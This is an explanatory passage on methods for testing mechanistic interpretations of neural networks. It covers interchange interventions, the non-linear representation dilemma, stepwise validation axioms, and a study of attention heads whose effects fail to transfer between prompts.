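Both head types have scores for one proposed behaviour each. A more general way to test a role is to write down the algorithm the model supposedly follows and check whether the model responds to interventions as the algorithm would. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. The hypothesis is that it first calculates $x + y$ and then adds $z$. The test has five steps:

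1. Choose a location in the network that might hold the value of $x + y$.
2. Run the network on one input, such as (4, 5, 6), and save the activation at that location.
3. Run the network on another input, such as (1, 2, 3), but insert the saved activation.
4. Work out what the algorithm would output after the same swap. Here it would use 4 + 5 instead of 1 + 2, so the total would be 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.
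5. Compare this prediction with the network's output, and repeat with other pairs of inputs.

The choice of inputs matters a lot. The next table shows what the network would output for (1, 2, 3) after the swap if the location carried different numbers.

| What the location carries | Output after swap from (4, 5, 6) | Output after swap from (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
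| $x$ | 9 | 9 |
| $y$ | 9 | 11 |
| $z$ | 9 | 12 |
| $x$ and $y$ | 12 | 14 |
| $x$ and $z$ | 12 | 15 |
| $y$ and $z$ | 12 | 17 |
| All three | 15 | 20 |

An output of 12 after the first swap fits the hypothesis and two others equally well. The second swap distinguishes all three. Geiger and colleagues require the prediction to hold for every pair of inputs, which means a million pairs for numbers from 0 to 9.

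Even a perfect result would not show that the network has added $x$ and $y$ by that point. A location that stored the two numbers separately would give the same outputs, because swapping the whole location would transfer both. A researcher could check whether 4 and 5 produce the same activation there as 3 and 6, which have the same sum.

The same method can test a claim about a copying head. Suppose a model is given "red lamp, blue cup, red" and continues with "lamp". The head's output might carry the word "lamp", or it might carry only the word's position, which later heads can use to find it. Swapping in the head's output from "red chair, blue cup, red" should change the answer to "chair" under the first hypothesis but leave it at "lamp" under the second, since the position is the same. Swapping in its output from "blue cup, red lamp, red" should have no effect under the first hypothesis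 but change the answer to "cup" under the second. Ablating the head could damage the answer under either hypothesis.

In larger networks, researchers report interchange-intervention accuracy instead of requiring every swap to succeed. *Causal Abstraction* notes that this score equals ordinary accuracy when each input is swapped with itself. Swaps between inputs that give the proposed variable the same value are also a weak test, because the algorithm predicts no change in the answer. A high score is therefore informative only if the algorithm predicts that many of the swaps will change the answer.

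Geiger and colleagues applied their method to models that decide how two sentences relate, such as whether "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A simple algorithm solves these problems by comparing matching phrases and combining the results. A version of BERT trained on the task reached 88% accuracy, and the swaps showed that its internal structure partly matched the algorithm. A recurrent model with 46% accuracy showed no such structure. The comparison makes it more plausible that BERT did well because it combined phrases in this way.

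### Mappings that can fit any algorithm

The addition example assumes that a specific location corresponds to $x + y$. In practice, the relevant information may be spread over many numbers in an activation and mixed with other information. Researchers therefore often learn a transformation, usually a linear one such as a rotation, that separates it. They then make the swap in the transformed activation and convert the result back.

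Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction the test becomes trivial. For any algorithm and any network that both solve a task, there is a transformation under which the network passes every swap. The proof assumes, among other things, that each layer keeps all the information about the input, that each layer can produce every possible output, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm's variables to fit.

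The addition network helps explain why this works. Suppose a layer only stores $x$, $y$ and $z$ separately. A sufficiently flexible transformation can read $x$ and $y$, add them, and output the sum as if the layer already contained it. After a swap, it can work backwards to an activation that makes the network output the predicted total. The network then passes the test because the transformation did the addition.

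Sutter and colleagues also found this problem in experiments. They compared Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters with an algorithm that completes sentences like the one about Mary and John by using the order of the names. Only the larger models had learned the task, but flexible transformations made even models with random weights match the algorithm perfectly. Linear transformations came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model. In a small network trained on a different task, linear transformations made the algorithm's variables harder to locate in deeper layers, but this pattern disappeared with flexible ones.

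Allowing only linear transformations avoids the trivial result, but it assumes that models store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this assumption is sometimes false, and they see no principled way to decide how complex a transformation should be.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, co-written by Icard, who helped introduce the swap method for neural networks, responds to this result. It accepts that such a network implements every algorithm in a minimal sense, but denies that this makes every algorithm a good explanation. A good explanation should also predict what the system does in new situations. For example, if a child uses a general notion of sameness to judge whether two shapes or two faces match, the child should also be able to judge whether two arrows match. The paper cites evidence that variables located with linear transformations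 help predict how language models handle changed versions of a task.

Testing the explanation on new inputs helps, but new inputs of the same kind are not enough. Sutter and colleagues measured accuracy on inputs they had not used to learn the transformations, and the untrained models still passed. The new inputs have to differ in a way that should not matter if the explanation is right, such as in topic or sentence structure. It also helps to check that the model can do the task, since an untrained model has no successful behaviour to explain.

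The objection is weaker when a researcher swaps a head's whole output, because this copies the vector unchanged and no learned transformation can contribute to the match. Someone who tries hundreds of heads and several algorithms may still find a match by chance, which is another reason to test the chosen head on new kinds of text.

### Axioms for each step of an explanation

The interchange test compares only final outputs, so an explanation could pass even if its intermediate steps were wrong. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose axioms for checking each step as well. They divide the model and the explanation into the same number of steps. A function $\alpha_i$ translates the model's activation $s_i$ after step $i$ into the explanation's terms, and $\gamma_i$ translates in the other direction.

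Let $h_i$ be step $i$ of the explanation, and let $v_i$ be the value the explanation reaches after $i$ steps on its own. Then $h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(s_{i-1}))$ is the value the explanation predicts for step $i$ when it starts from the model's actual state just before that step.

| Axiom | Condition |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | $\alpha_i(s_i) = v_i$ |
| Component equivalence | $\alpha_i(s_i) = h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(s_{i-1}))$ |
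| Prefix replaceability | The model gives its usual output when it continues from $\gamma_i(v_i)$ |
| Component replaceability | The model gives its usual output when it continues from $\gamma_i(h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(s_{i-1})))$ |

Each condition must hold at every step for at least a fraction $1 - \varepsilon$ of inputs. A researcher can estimate $\varepsilon$ by counting violations on a test set and calculating a confidence interval.

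In the addition example with input (4, 5, 6), prefix equivalence requires the value read from the network after the first step to be 9. Prefix replaceability requires the network to still output 15 when the researcher translates the explanation's 9 and the unused 6 into an activation and runs the rest of the network from it.

The component axioms check steps one at a time, while the prefix axioms check everything up to a given point. Both are necessary because small errors can accumulate. If an explanation has ten steps and each is wrong on 2% of inputs, the whole explanation could be wrong on up to 20%. With 50 such steps, it could be wrong on every input. Palumbo and colleagues point out that a well-known study of a network that does modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, provided the kind of evidence that the component axioms require but not the kind that the prefix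 axioms require.

They also applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer that decides, with 99.76% accuracy, whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has ten clauses and up to five variables, so there are at most 32 combinations of true and false. According to their explanation, the first layer identifies the clauses and the second tries the combinations. Attention patterns were enough to interpret the first layer but not the second, so they fitted decision trees to the model's behaviour for the second. They report that the explanation satisfies the axioms.

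Palumbo and colleagues regard the four axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient. For example, the axioms alone do not limit how complex $\alpha_i$ and $\gamma_i$ can be. If $\alpha_1$ could add, it would output 9 for an activation that stored only 4 and 5. The axioms therefore need a restriction on the translations, for the same reason the interchange test does. The axioms are also hard to satisfy for a large language model, because they require an account of every step, and most claims about heads describe only one.

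### Four properties that can come apart

Many studies show that ablating a head damages a behaviour, that its output contains information relevant to the task, and that restoring the output repairs the damage. These findings do not establish a full algorithm. In *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Philip Quirke tested whether heads with these three properties also carry an operation, such as addition, that transfers to another prompt.

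Quirke tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral. Each was given five types of question, about arithmetic, comparisons, properties of numbers, dates and times, plus a control set of factual questions, making 18 combinations of model and question type. For each combination, Quirke looked for up to five heads whose removal harmed performance on that type more than on any other. Quirke found clearly selective sets of heads in 13 combinations and sets with wider effects in two more.

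A simple classifier was 76–93% accurate at identifying the question type from the selected heads' outputs. In 92% of cases, one Llama head's output also showed which property of a number the question asked about. But the classifier distinguished question types at least as well using random heads from the same layers. Information about the task was widely available, so finding it in a head was little evidence that the head had a special role.

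For the third property, Quirke used the single-prompt restoration test described earlier. Qwen's leading arithmetic head was needed almost only during the answer. Restoring it there repaired all the damage, while restoring it during the prompt repaired 2%. Removing it also caused about as many wrong answers on another question type, mainly questions about times, as it did on arithmetic. The head seems to support answers of this kind in general rather than do arithmetic. Similarly, Huang's copying heads were not clearly specific to copying.

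The results for questions about times were more promising. Removing five heads from Qwen lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats on these questions, and by at most 0.486 nats on other types. Restoring the leading head while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing it, but restoring it during the answer repaired only 6%. We would expect this pattern if the head signalled whether to add or subtract.

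The transfer test checks that interpretation. Take the questions "What time is it 3 hours after 2:00?" and "What time is it 3 hours before 2:00?", with the answers 5:00 and 11:00. If the head's output means "add", moving it from the first question to the second should make the model favour 5:00. Ordinary activation patching also moves outputs between prompts, but an increase for 5:00 could have other causes. The output might carry the answer itself, or general information about the first prompt. Quirke therefore compared the result with several controls:

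- In a same-computation control, both prompts ask for the same operation but differ in other ways.
- In a same-answer control, the prompts ask for different operations but have the same answer.
- In a same-prompt control, the prompt receives its own output again, which should change nothing.
- A matched random control makes a change of the same size without the proposed content.

Quirke counted a transfer as successful only if it had a larger effect than these controls and changed which answer the model ranked first.

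Moving the head's output from addition to subtraction questions raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, making that answer more than three times as likely. The same-computation control, which had no change of operation to transfer, produced a larger increase of 1.338. Answers that were merely in the right format also became more likely. The head's output evidently carried general information about the prompt, and there was no sign that it specifically carried "add".

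The head's location fits this reading. It is in the first layer, like three of Huang's copying heads, and later components may need its output to process the question at all.

Results were similar for the other heads that the models needed mainly while reading the prompt. The table gives one example for each combination of model and question type.

| Model and questions | Damage repaired during the prompt | Change in the other prompt's answer (nats) | Why the transfer failed |
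|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | 82% | +1.209 | A control rose by 1.338 |
| Llama, number properties | 100% | +0.001 | Almost no effect |
| Llama, comparisons | 95% | −0.210 | The answer became less likely |
| Mistral, dates | 102% | +0.001 | Almost no effect |
| Mistral, comparisons | 95% | +0.126 | Controls had similar effects |

Repairing the damage in the same prompt therefore did not predict transfer to another prompt. In the Llama and Mistral rows with almost no effect, the head's output may have been nearly the same regardless of the operation in the prompt, so moving it changed very little.

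### What the failed transfers can show

A failed transfer is good evidence against a role only if the test would have detected a head with that role. Quirke ran two positive controls to check this. In the first, adding a function vector to a Qwen prompt that did not specify the task raised the success rate on comparison questions from 26.7% to 80%. So the general method of adding an internal state and measuring the answers can work. But the same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison, as prompts in the transfer tests do.

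For the second, Quirke trained a small transformer to add or subtract numbers from 0 to 9 and keep only the last digit. In one of three training runs, the model stored the operation compactly in the residual stream. In that run, replacing the prompt's operation with another one through an intervention raised the share of answers that followed the inserted operation from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the strongest random control. The other two runs did not form such a compact state, so they can't be used to judge the test's sensitivity.

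Neither control involved moving a head's output in a full-size model against an explicit instruction, so a failed transfer could have another explanation. If several heads read the word "before" in a question, changing one head's output to "after" may not change the answer, even if that head carries the operation. Moving the outputs of several heads together would partly address this. Quirke's tests of five-head sets also failed, but those sets may not have included all the relevant heads.

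Quirke also looked for a transferable operation in longer calculations, such as $(a + b) \times c$ and $(a - b) \times c$. A direction in Qwen's residual stream clearly distinguished the inner addition from the inner subtraction. Adding that direction to the stream produced the other operation's answer in none of 32 trials, whether from addition to subtraction or the reverse, which puts the true rate below about 11% with 95% confidence. For the multiplication problems, the intervention strongly affected the output in only one of these two cases, so the failure in the other is weaker evidence.

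The study's coverage is also incomplete. The full transfer test with matched controls covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of models and computation types. Each computation type had 25 questions with fixed wording, and most of the results for individual heads lack confidence intervals. The study's conclusion that the four properties don't always occur together needs only a few clear cases, and the time questions in Qwen provide one. Quirke does not make the general claim that heads don't carry operations, which would need many more cases.
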